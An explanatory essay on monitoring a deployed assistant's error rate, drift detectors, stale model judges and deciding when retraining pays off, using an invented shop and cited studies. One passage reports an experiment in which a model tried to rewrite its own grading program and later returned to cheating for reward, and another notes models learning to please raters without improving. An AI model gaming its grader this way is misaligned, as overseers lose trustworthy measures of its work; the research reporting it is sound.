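1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Checking more often makes this worse, even when each check reuses most of the earlier data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong 10% of the time when they computed it once per sample, but when they recomputed it after each new result, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

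The shop could divide the 5% among the 30 days, but it would then need at least 18 errors in a day to raise an alarm. At a true error rate of 6%, this would happen on only about 6% of days, and the shop would wait two and a half weeks on average. This method wastes evidence because it uses only one day's errors at a time, so several days with 13 errors would never raise an alarm.

### A window that adjusts its own length

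Combining several days of data means choosing how many to include. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and a long one mixes old answers with new. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) adjusts the window's length to the data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced it for data streams in general.

For the shop, ADWIN would keep a list of recent audit verdicts, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and add each new verdict to the end. After each addition, it tries every way of cutting the list into an older and a newer part, and compares their error rates. If any two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the oldest verdicts and tries again. The list grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. The version of the limit that takes account of variance is:

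limit = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of verdicts in the two parts, n is their sum, σ² is the variance of all the verdicts in the list, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. If the shop has 73,000 verdicts from a year of steady audits and sets δ to 5%, a rise from 4% to 6% would take about three weeks to exceed the limit, and a jump to 12% would take about two days.

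ADWIN is slow to detect small changes because its limit allows for every possible cut, but the cut it finds gives a rough date for the change, which engineers can compare with the release log. This works best for abrupt changes. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) distinguishes these from gradual changes, in which the average moves a little at every step, so no single date is right.

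ADWIN doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated checks, since δ limits false alarms at each update, not over the life of the system. ADWIN also reacts to improvements and to changes in the mix of questions. In tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, Prati and de Faria found that error-rate detectors raised extra false alarms when only the mix of labels changed, while a detector that tracked each class separately did not.

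### A test that allows checking at any time

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that an operator can check after every verdict, for as long as the system runs. It has four steps:

1. Choose how large a rise to tolerate, and the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From a sample judged when the component was working well, calculate an upper bound on its normal error rate.
3. After each new verdict, or each batch, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
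4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated rise.

The lower bound has to hold at every moment at once, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't. One way to get such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98. If the true error rate is 4%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays, so an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. If the error rate is 6% from the start, the money typically grows about two and a half times a day and reaches $20 in three or four days.

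This simple bet assumes that the shop knows the normal rate and wants to detect a rise to 6% in particular. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds require neither assumption, and one of them also allows the error rate to keep changing, but the bounds are somewhat less sensitive. In their simulation with 1,000 baseline examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. The margin would be smaller at the shop's lower error rate, but probably still more than one point.

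A long quiet period also delays detection. At an error rate of 4%, the gambler's money typically falls by more than half each day, so after a quiet month a rise to 6% would take about another month to trigger the alarm. The average since monitoring began has the same weakness, because one bad week barely changes an average over many good months. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee but still limits how often false alarms occur. If the shop started a new $1 bet each day and set the alarm at $365, false alarms would be at least a year apart on average, and a rise to 6% would take about a week to detect. Larger rises would be detected sooner, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relationship for a related test.

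The test ignores changes that do no harm, so the operator doesn't have to investigate every change. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a model that reads handwritten digits on three kinds of distorted image. Only shifted digits consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although these look the least damaged to a person. Even a real decline doesn't prove that retraining is worthwhile.

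Later work tries to detect decline with fewer human verdicts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with many verdicts from a model judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

error rate = judge's rate on unreviewed answers + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate) on reviewed answers

Suppose the shop's model judge flags 7.2% of unreviewed answers. In the audit sample, it flags 7.0% and reviewers find 4.0% wrong. The estimated error rate is then 7.2 + 4.0 − 7.0 = 4.2%. Unlike the correction based on a fixed catch rate, this one uses fresh human verdicts each time, so if the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased.

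Adding model verdicts to human ones sped up detection modestly in a test by Zhang and colleagues. They monitored a small question-answering model, with one human verdict and 15 model verdicts at each step, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the accepted limit at step 280. With both kinds of verdict, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human verdicts alone. The strongest judge they tried brought it forward to about 450. In a separate image test, a method with no human verdicts raised no alarm in the time allowed.

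*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to test the current error rate instead of the average since monitoring began, so a long good period has less effect on the result. *WATCH* (2025) is designed to adapt to mild changes, raise an alarm at harmful ones and help find the cause.

### Verdicts that arrive late

So far every verdict has arrived on the day of the answer. If the hardest answers take longer to judge, the latest days will look better than they are. Suppose the shop's reviewers settle 180 of the day's 200 audited answers at once and pass the 20 hardest to a specialist, who takes a week. If half of the day's eight errors are among those 20, the finished verdicts show 4 errors in 180 answers, or 2.2%, instead of 8 in 200, or 4%.

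Prati and de Faria say that a delay unrelated to the model or the verdict only makes the estimate out of date, but a delay that depends on either biases it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) gives the example of card fraud, where fraudulent payments come to light quickly but most genuine ones count as genuine only after a fixed period. The first verdicts therefore overstate the amount of fraud. Customer complaints have the same effect, because a complaint can reveal a wrong answer within days, while a right answer produces no signal.

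The simplest remedy is to compare days at the same stage. The shop can compare today's same-day figure with the usual 2.2%, or wait a week and compare complete audits. For a betting test, it should enter the verdicts in the order the assistant gave the answers, and only once the day's audit is complete. If it entered complaints as they came in and added the right answers later, the gambler could win $20 even if quality had not changed.

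An operator that can't wait can count each unfinished answer at its estimated chance of being wrong. If a model judge gives each of the 20 hard answers a 20% chance, they add four expected errors and the total is the correct 4%. If it gives them 10%, the total is 3%. Prati and de Faria use a classifier's own probabilities this way and find that the estimate's error depends on how accurate those probabilities are. In some settings on real data, the method corrected one measure, the share of true cases found, but it only partly corrected others. Solozobov warns that under concept drift, when the operator most needs these estimates, those based on a model's confidence usually become too optimistic.

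### How a judge goes stale

A model judge can become less accurate without changing. A reward model, for instance, learns from human judgements of outputs from an earlier version of the component. It can't reproduce those judgements perfectly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs it has examples of. Once the component's outputs change, a different approximation would be best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that even unlimited judgements of the old outputs might not lead to the best component. Meta has published figures on how its own reward models lose accuracy over time.

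Unfamiliar prompts cause similar problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse. The reward model was less reliable on mathematics prompts, and leaving them in this stage lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar outputs better.

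Preferences and rules can also change while the judge keeps applying the old ones. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes one remedy, giving older preference data exponentially less weight. It also describes a coding experiment where the model could rewrite the program that graded it. The model tried this at the start and failed, then solved the tasks properly. It returned to cheating once that earned more reward than further improvement, so a check in the middle of training could have found nothing wrong.

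*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends monitoring the distribution of scores, the judge's rejection rate, how often judges disagree, and outputs that score unusually high but do poorly on an independent check. Fewer flags after a release can mean that answers have improved or that the judge is missing more problems, as is also true with human reviewers.

The audit can settle this if the shop also runs the judge on the audited answers. Two weeks of audits contain about 112 errors, enough to estimate the judge's catch rate to within about 9 percentage points. That would reveal a fall from 60% to 40%. The shop can also rerun the judge on a fixed set of old answers. If those verdicts have changed, the judge has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated the model. If they haven't, but the judge now agrees less often with reviewers on new answers, the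 assistant's outputs or the shop's rules have changed in ways the judge handles less well.

### When to refresh the judge

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested judges that they refreshed during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each judge started as the same model as the one being trained, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert.

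For one kind of judge, they changed only the grading prompt. The expert scored about 100 new outputs every 50 training steps. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, the judge was rewarding the wrong things (over-optimisation), and training stopped while a stronger model rewrote the grading instructions from fresh expert feedback. They fine-tuned the other kind of judge on new expert critiques at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

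| Judge | Refreshed | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original prompt | Never | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten instructions | When expert scores fell | 35% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned, less data | At fixed intervals | 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, more data | At fixed intervals | 100% | 100% |

These results don't show that fixed intervals are better, because the kind of judge and the amount of data changed along with the timing. On the stories, rewriting the instructions used about 3,000 expert judgements in total, while the largest fine-tuning run used 20,000 at the start and another 10,000 at each refresh. Nobody tried refreshing a fine-tuned judge only when expert scores fell.

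In the experiments, the judge and the expert agreed less about which outputs were better as training went on, and agreement fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. Falling agreement is therefore a warning sign, but agreement sometimes stayed positive while the expert's scores were already dropping, so it can't replace checking those scores. Measuring agreement well also took around 1,000 expert judgements. In the runs with rewritten instructions, most of the expert's work went into such checks and into choosing between prompts.

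Waiting for a clear decline is also risky, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. With the original prompt, it began within a few hundred steps, but the starting point varied between runs with identical data. A judge trained only on the expert's numbers, without the written critiques, failed within 200 steps of every refresh. A fixed interval therefore has to suit the judge, and operators with a new judge should check it often until they know how long it stays reliable.

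Ye and Benton also restarted the story training from the original model, using judges saved from different rounds. Judges refreshed once or twice on newer outputs led to the full improvement, but the first judge, which had learned only from the original model's outputs, did not. If the shop goes back to its base model for a new cycle, it should keep the latest judge.

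## Deciding whether a new cycle is worth its cost

Before retraining in response to a rise in errors, the operator needs to know whether a new cycle would prevent enough of them to justify its cost.

### What a cycle costs

A cycle costs the invented shop €2,500, which could break down like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Corrections | 1,000 at three minutes each, at €20 an hour | €1,000 |
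| Compute | Training and test runs | €200 |
| Testing and approval | 40 hours at €20 | €800 |
| Risk of a worse version | One release in five adds 250 errors a day for ten days, at €1 each | €500 |

The last item is easy to forget because no one bills the shop for it. The daily audit doesn't belong in the table, because the shop pays for it whether or not it retrains. The corrections don't belong there either if reviewers would write them anyway, for example to improve the returns page. A cycle then costs only €1,500.

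*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) lists similar costs: computing, staff to deploy and maintain the model, data collection and cleaning, and a higher risk after each release. To compare these costs with the harm from bad answers, the operator has to put a price on an error. The shop uses €1, a crude average, since a false refund promise costs far more than a wrong closing time.

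### The best interval for a steady decline

Suppose each new version of the assistant starts with 4% wrong answers, and the error rate then rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. The assistant makes two more errors each day than the day before, so the daily loss grows by g = €2 a day. The original 400 daily errors remain whatever the shop does, so they don't affect the choice. If a cycle costs c and the shop retrains every T days, then:

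average daily cost = c/T + gT/2

The first term spreads the cost of a cycle over the interval. The second is the average loss from the decline, which rises from zero to gT before the next release. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + g/2, is zero:

T = √(2c/g) = √(2 × 2,500 / 2) = 50 days

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Extra errors, per day | Total, per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 days | €250 | €10 | €260 |
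| 50 days | €50 | €50 | €100 |
| 200 days | €12.50 | €200 | €212.50 |

The exact date matters little. Retraining every 35 days or every 70 days would cost about €106 a day in either case. If the shop misjudged the cost of a cycle by a factor of four, its interval would be off by a factor of two, but its daily cost would be only 25% above the minimum.

A slow pipeline adds to the loss without changing the best interval. If 20 days pass between the last training example and the release, every version is 20 days out of date when it goes live. This delay costs an extra €40 a day, whatever the interval.

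After 50 days, the accumulated loss from extra errors is gT²/2 = €2,500, which equals the cost of a cycle. The shop can therefore keep a running total of this loss and retrain when it reaches €2,500. If the decline is steady, this rule gives the same 50 days, and the shop doesn't need to know g in advance.

### Where the interval rule breaks down

The formula assumes a steady decline. Suppose instead that a change in the shop's rules raises the error rate from 4% to 6% overnight, and no edit to the prompt or the documents helps. The shop loses €200 a day. The next scheduled cycle is 25 days away on average, so waiting for it would cost an average of €5,000. Under the running-total rule, a cycle would start after about 12 days. Retraining at once would be cheaper, but would waste €2,500 if the problem went away by itself within a few days. For a single change of this kind, following the running-total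 rule never costs more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight.

The shop may also be unsure whether anything has really changed. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives this rule:

retrain if P(change) > cost of retraining / cost of not retraining after a real change

If a loss of €200 a day would otherwise last 50 days, the threshold is 2,500 / 10,000, or 25%. The shop should therefore retrain even if it thinks a false alarm is more likely than a real change. The paper also recommends requiring less evidence around known events, such as a price change or a product launch, and more in quiet periods.

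*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) uses a threshold that looks different, the cost of retraining divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of waiting. The two thresholds agree if the cost of waiting is what the shop would have saved by retraining after paying for the cycle, here €7,500. The paper's main rule is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. The rule works only with a sensible choice of period. If the shop applied it daily to the steady decline, it would wait 1,250 days, until the loss reached €2,500 a day.

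The formula also assumes that retraining removes the extra errors. If half of the growth comes from missing pages, retraining can only address the other half, so g is €1 and the best interval is 71 days. If all of the growth comes from missing pages, the shop shouldn't retrain. Before paying for full testing, the shop can check whether retraining helps by training a candidate and comparing it with the current version on recent audit questions.

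A short interval may also leave too few new examples to learn from. The shop's reviewers check 200 flagged answers a day and find about 67 errors. In ten days they find 670, but only about 16 of those come from the increase in errors since the last release, and the rest were already common. After 50 days, the shop can choose its 1,000 corrections from more than 3,000 errors, about 370 of which come from the increase.

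### Forecasting the next version's accuracy

Regol and colleagues drop the assumption of a steady decline. They divide time into periods and ask before each one whether to retrain or keep the current model. Up to a constant factor, the cost to minimise is:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + Σₜ error rate in period t of the latest model

α = c / (e × N)

Here c is the cost of retraining, e is the cost of an error and N is the number of predictions in a period. With one-day periods, the shop's α is 2,500 / (1 × 10,000) = 0.25, so a cycle costs as much as getting a quarter of one day's answers wrong.

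They also prove an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile:

best number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

T is now the number of periods the operator is planning for. L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. For the shop, L is 0.0002 and the square root is about 35. If the shop plans to replace the assistant within 36 days, it shouldn't retrain again. The limit is loose, however. If the shop starts with a fresh version, even one well-timed cycle would be worthwhile only if the assistant stayed in use for at least about 71 days. Over a full year, the limit allows up to 329 retrainings, while the interval formula gives about seven.

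To choose the dates, Regol and colleagues propose a method called UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster):

1. Test each past model on the data from later periods. Seven past periods give 21 such results.
2. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the time between them and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. Forecast the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including later retrainings, with a range of uncertainty for each.
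4. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two forecasts, and retrain if retraining has the lower one.
5. Add the new results and repeat in the next period.

Comparing high percentiles means choosing the option whose bad outcome would cost less. This did better than comparing medians on five of six datasets, though the differences were small.

The researchers tested UPF on seven datasets, two of them synthetic, with eight decisions in each. Most of the models were small classifiers built from decision trees, but those for the wildlife photos were larger image models. The researchers averaged the total cost over a range of values of α. The table shows how far each method's cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen with perfect hindsight. CARA is an earlier cost-aware method.

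| Dataset | Best drift detector | Best version of CARA | UPF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity prices | 16.0% | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Synthetic, inputs change | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Synthetic, correct labels change | 20.1% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| Flight delays | 18.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Fake reviews | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Game reviews | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Wildlife photos | 49.6% | 50.3% | 22.1% |

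UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays, despite the abstract's claim that UPF consistently beat the other methods. UPF's lead was clear on only three datasets, and it was within half a percentage point of CARA on the other four. The comparison somewhat favors the other methods, because it uses their best setting for each dataset, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

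Drift detectors did poorly because they ignore the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained once on average, whether retraining was cheap (α = 0.1) or expensive (α = 0.9). UPF retrained 2.5 times when it was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive. The best numbers in hindsight were 5.6 and zero, so UPF still retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap.

According to Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a team needs only a rough α and some records of past performance. In a test on one dataset, α had to be far off before UPF's cost rose by more than 1%. At one version every 50 days, the shop would need almost a year to collect records for seven versions, and it would have to keep the old versions and test them on later audits. UPF still had the lowest cost on five of six datasets with four past periods, which would take the shop about 200 days.

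### CARA and its assumptions

CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm) estimates how much worse an old model's answers are on the questions people actually ask. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agent whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agent's model becomes less accurate overall, but retraining it would hardly help those customers.

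For each new question, CARA averages the old model's errors on recent examples with known answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. It then subtracts the same weighted average computed on the model's training examples. The difference is the staleness cost, which is meant to count only the harm that has appeared since training. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same unit, for example by deciding that five seconds of training count as much as 150 wrong predictions.

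One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another retrains when the accumulated staleness cost passes a threshold, and a third retrains at a fixed interval. CARA chooses the threshold or interval by searching for the value that would have had the lowest cost on past data. The second version is similar to the shop's running total, except that the shop sets its threshold at the cost of a cycle.

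This table shows the extra cost over perfect hindsight on three real datasets:

| Dataset | CARA, threshold | CARA, fixed interval | ADWIN | Never retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 286% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% | 141% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 74% | 189% |

These figures favour CARA because they use its own staleness cost, which it was built to minimise. According to the abstract, CARA is also more accurate than drift detectors, but this holds only where retraining is cheap. Averaged over all retraining costs, the threshold version was less accurate than ADWIN on all three datasets. On forest cover, its accuracy was 66% against ADWIN's 80%, though it saved money by retraining about 17 times instead of 43.

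Retraining at a fixed interval did well only when the data followed a regular pattern. On one synthetic dataset whose questions had no such pattern, it cost three times as much as the best schedule.

CARA assumes that similar questions have similar correct answers. This is risky for the shop, where questions about coats bought online and at a branch look almost the same but may have different answers. CARA also needs recent examples with known answers before each decision, and it sets its threshold only once. Regol and colleagues add that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult and the data hardly change. The shop can get CARA's main benefit more simply from its own audit sample, which comes from real traffic and so already gives more weight to errors on common questions.

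### Rules learned by trial and error

A team can also train a model to decide when to retrain. *AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) trains this decision model in simulation, so that it doesn't have to learn from mistakes in service. The simulation covers many ways in which the data might change. At each step, the decision model receives the classifier's recent accuracy, its accuracy at the last update, the time since then and some other details, and chooses whether to update the classifier. Its reward for an update is the gain in accuracy minus a penalty. The decision model can keep learning after deployment.

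The researchers tested AMUSE on 50 simulated histories of 500 periods each. In the harder test, the training simulation underestimated how fast the data would change and left out sudden jumps. After a penalty for each update equal to 5% of one period's predictions, average accuracy was 67.5% with AMUSE, 66.0% with the same number of updates at equal intervals, and 52.8% with no updates. Most of the gain therefore came from updating at equal intervals, and AMUSE's choice of dates added another 1.5 percentage points. The better of two drift detectors reached 67.0%, but with more than twice as many updates. When the penalty was close to zero, updating every period did about as well as AMUSE. The tests used no real data, so even the small gain from better timing is uncertain in practice.

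A newer system, DARE (Drift-Aware Retraining Engine), learns from recorded data instead. The method in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) uses current measurements to estimate the reward of fine-tuning and of waiting. It adds a bonus to the option whose estimate is less certain, then picks the option with the higher total. The reward includes the change in performance, the running time and a penalty for every update.

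The main test was to predict which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. DARE spent 88.3% less time on updates than a fixed schedule of one update every ten batches, and 85.4% less than a threshold rule. It spent 30.6% less than a schedule that also made about nine updates of the same kind, so this last difference probably reflects how long individual updates happened to take. The totals were also tiny, at 0.27 seconds for DARE and 2.29 seconds for the ten-batch schedule.

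The larger problem is that the flight model hardly worked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on late and on punctual flights, was between 0.50 and 0.51 with every rule that updated it, and guessing gives 0.50. Valli V and Ji argue that the rules can still be distinguished by F1, which combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that were predicted. DARE had the highest F1, at 0.21, but a model that called every flight late would have scored about 0.30, because about 17.5% of flights were late. The test shows that DARE can update less often, but it can't show that DARE chooses good times to update, because no update made the model useful.

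In a side experiment, DARE made 169 updates when the reward measured accuracy and eight when it measured F1. A team that trained such a rule on thumbs-up ratings instead of audited errors might also get a very different schedule. For the threshold rule, a setting chosen for the flight data didn't work reliably on the electricity data.

### Calendars against alarms

A calendar can beat rules that react to errors or drift, as Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found in 3,933 runs. In the main comparison, the model stayed fixed between retrainings, and each rule could use at most 5, 10 or 20 of them. The data changed halfway through. The table shows accuracy after the change on synthetic data:

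| Kind of change | Calendar | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often used up its retrainings on false alarms before anything had changed, and ADWIN rarely detected gradual change. The reactive rules did better only when the data switched back and forth, and that difference could be due to chance.

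The threshold failed partly because it was set too close to the normal error rate of 23.8%. Retraining started whenever the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. Chance alone typically moves the rate by 3 points over that many predictions, so false alarms were almost certain. A better-calibrated alarm would have wasted fewer retrainings.

For example, with the steady decline of 0.02 points a day, the shop's weekly alarm, set at 69 errors in 1,400 audited answers, would start a cycle after about 34 days on average and cost about €115 a day, compared with €100 for the 50-day calendar. After a sudden jump to 6%, the alarm would usually go off within two weeks, before the loss reached €2,800, while the calendar would lose €5,000 on average. A calendar with an alarm for sudden changes therefore seems sensible for the shop. Dasari suggests such a combination as future work but didn't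 test it.

A retraining also has to finish before the next one is due. In Dasari's simulation, a new retraining couldn't start while another was under way, so when each took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped.

The best rule for deciding when to retrain can depend on how heavily retraining is weighted against wrong predictions. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared six rules on 13 data streams. Their own system, which could retrain, alert a person or return to the previous model, did meaningfully worse than the simpler rules in some cases, although they had predicted it never would. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, the best rule was usually to retrain at every opportunity or whenever a detector found drift. When it counted as much as 200 wrong predictions, no rule was consistently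 better than the others across the streams.

On four streams, their system beat frequent retraining, drift-triggered retraining and never retraining, but only when the number of wrong predictions counted as equal to one retraining was within a certain range. On the forest cover data, that range was 146 to 1,706, and above it never retraining did better. The shop counts a retraining as equal to 2,500 errors, which is above that range, but the whole forest cover stream is only as long as 58 days of the shop's traffic, so a retraining there had much less time to prevent enough errors to be worthwhile.

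Their system also needed about 6,400 predictions to collect correct labels, retrain and test. On four streams, the data changed again before that many predictions had passed, or never stopped changing, and the system did worse than drift-triggered retraining on three of them. Similarly, if the shop changes its returns rules for a two-week sale, a three-week cycle would finish after the sale ends, so the shop should edit the prompt instead.

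### Five kinds of rule compared

| Rule | When a cycle starts | What it requires | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | On fixed dates | Rough values for c and g | Steady decline | Slow response to sudden change |
| Error threshold | When audited errors pass a limit | Regular audits | Sudden, lasting change | False alarms, and no account of costs |
| Data volume | After a set number of corrections | A count of usable examples | Scarce training data | Depends on traffic and reviewers' effort |
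| Forecast | When retraining has the lower predicted cost | Old versions tested on later data | Decline that follows a pattern | Little history, or a new kind of change |
| Continuous | When the last cycle ends | Cheap cycles and fast verdicts | Heavy traffic | Little time for testing |

A data-volume rule correctly shortens the retraining interval in a busy season, but by too much. If the shop's traffic doubles, the same rise in the error rate costs twice as much, so g becomes €4 and the best interval falls from 50 days to 35. A rule that counts corrections would halve the interval to 25 days if the reviewers kept up with the extra traffic.

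The case for continuous retraining depends mostly on how much a cycle costs. The shop's formula would give Cursor's five-hour interval only if a cycle cost about four cents. But Cursor has other reasons to retrain so often that the formula leaves out, such as keeping its data on-policy.

Dasari also tested a model that learned from every new example as soon as its label arrived. Full retraining then made no practical difference, whatever the rule for starting it. But this model was a simple linear classifier that immediately received the correct label for every prediction. A deployed language model receives only a few verdicts, which are often late or unreliable.

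### From classifiers to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed set of labels, such as late or punctual. The cost comparison and the warnings about false alarms and slow pipelines apply to any component, but it is much less clear that the same rule would perform best for a language model rated by people.

An operator first has to measure how fast its language model is declining. The shop's error rate would differ by 0.6 points between the first and second month after a release, but with 200 audited answers a day, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points either way, so after two months the shop still couldn't rule out that there was no decline. A rough interval is good enough if the estimate of g is off by a factor of two, but not if g is really zero. The shop should therefore combine the results of several cycles before it relies on the formula.

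Many of the classifiers were retrained from scratch on recent data, which removed most effects of the old data, whereas fine-tuning a language model on 1,000 corrections changes only part of its behaviour and can damage other skills. The shop can't assume that every cycle will bring the error rate back to 4%, so it should record how much each one improves the model.

If the shop used UPF to forecast its thumbs-up rate, it could conclude that every cycle was a success and that it should retrain more often, because a language model can learn to please its raters without becoming more accurate. Flight delays don't have this problem, since a model's predictions don't affect whether a flight is late. The shop's forecast should use audited errors instead of the thumbs-up rate.

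The choice of model can also matter as much as the choice of rule. On a stream of flight data with faulty inputs, Sadeghian and colleagues kept the same rule but switched to a different type of classifier. This raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.3%, a gain almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of their six rules. For a language model, the equivalent is often a new base model from the supplier. If the shop expects one soon, a new cycle has little time to pay for itself. Fifty days after the last release, retraining would save €100 a day, so the shop would need to use the retrained version for at least 25 days to recover the €2,500.

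## Testing the retrained version before it replaces the old one

Retraining saves the invented shop money only if the new version makes fewer errors. The release gate has to confirm that it does, starting with inexpensive tests that no customer sees and ending with a trial on live traffic.

### Tests on logged questions

The first test uses questions from the audit sample that the shop kept out of training. Each already has a careful verdict on the current version's answer. The new version answers the same questions, given the pages and earlier conversation from the log. Reviewers judge its answers mixed with some of the old ones, so that a change in their strictness isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant. Engineers should also remove test questions that closely resemble a training example.

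Regression tests come next. They check that the retrained version doesn't bring back failures that were already fixed or break cases that were handled correctly before. The sale coat belongs in this test set twice, as a branch purchase and as an online purchase.

Language models usually sample their answers, so test results vary between runs. If the model gets each of 300 test questions right 95% of the time, about 15 will fail in each run even when nothing has changed. Blocking a release after any failure would therefore block almost every release. The shop can instead run each question several times with both versions and compare the pass rates. It can also keep a short list of serious errors, such as falsely promising a refund, and stop to investigate if any of them occurs even once.

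Running the current version again also avoids a misleading comparison. Some of its logged errors were unlucky samples, so it will get some of those questions right on a second run. A new version that had learned nothing would also get some of them right, and would seem to have fixed those errors. The bias is reversed for questions the current version originally got right, because any version will get a few of them wrong on a new run.

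The test set needs many cases that the old version got right. If the new version gets all of 1,000 such cases right, the shop can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of the cases the old version handled correctly. That would still allow up to 29 new errors a day.

The shop should also test all its components together. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Retraining the first program makes it more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may get worse because the second program was tested with the old scores.

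### How a fixed test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable as engineers use it to make decisions. Suppose the shop has a fixed set of 2,000 questions and trains 20 candidate versions, all with a true error rate of 4%. If any two candidates get different verdicts on 1.5% of the questions, the lowest error rate measured among the 20 will typically be about 3.6%, by luck. The shop would release that candidate and report an improvement, but customers would still get wrong answers 4% of the time.

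The same thing happens over many cycles, because each time the shop keeps a version that did well on those 2,000 questions, it partly selects for luck. Training examples modelled on the test's failures inflate the score further, as they would with an audit sample. Meanwhile, the shop's products and rules change, so the old questions represent its traffic less well. If the test score keeps improving while the audited error rate stays the same, the test set is probably no longer reliable.

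The shop can use old questions freely to develop candidates, then test only the chosen one on fresh audit questions. At 200 audited answers a day, it collects 2,000 fresh questions every ten days. If the candidate fails and engineers use the results to improve it, they need a new sample to test the next version. The regression set can stay in use for years because it checks for known errors, but its score doesn't estimate the overall error rate.

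### How many answers it takes to detect an improvement

Suppose retraining lowers the error rate from 4% to 3.5%, which prevents 50 wrong answers a day. If reviewers judge a separate random sample of questions for each version, the number they need per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.035 × 0.965) / 0.005² ≈ 22,600

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many answers.

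Judging both versions would take 45,200 verdicts, or 226 days of audits. At one minute per verdict and €20 an hour, this would cost about €15,000. Preventing 50 errors a day is worth €2,500 over a 50-day cycle, so the test would cost six times what the improvement is worth.

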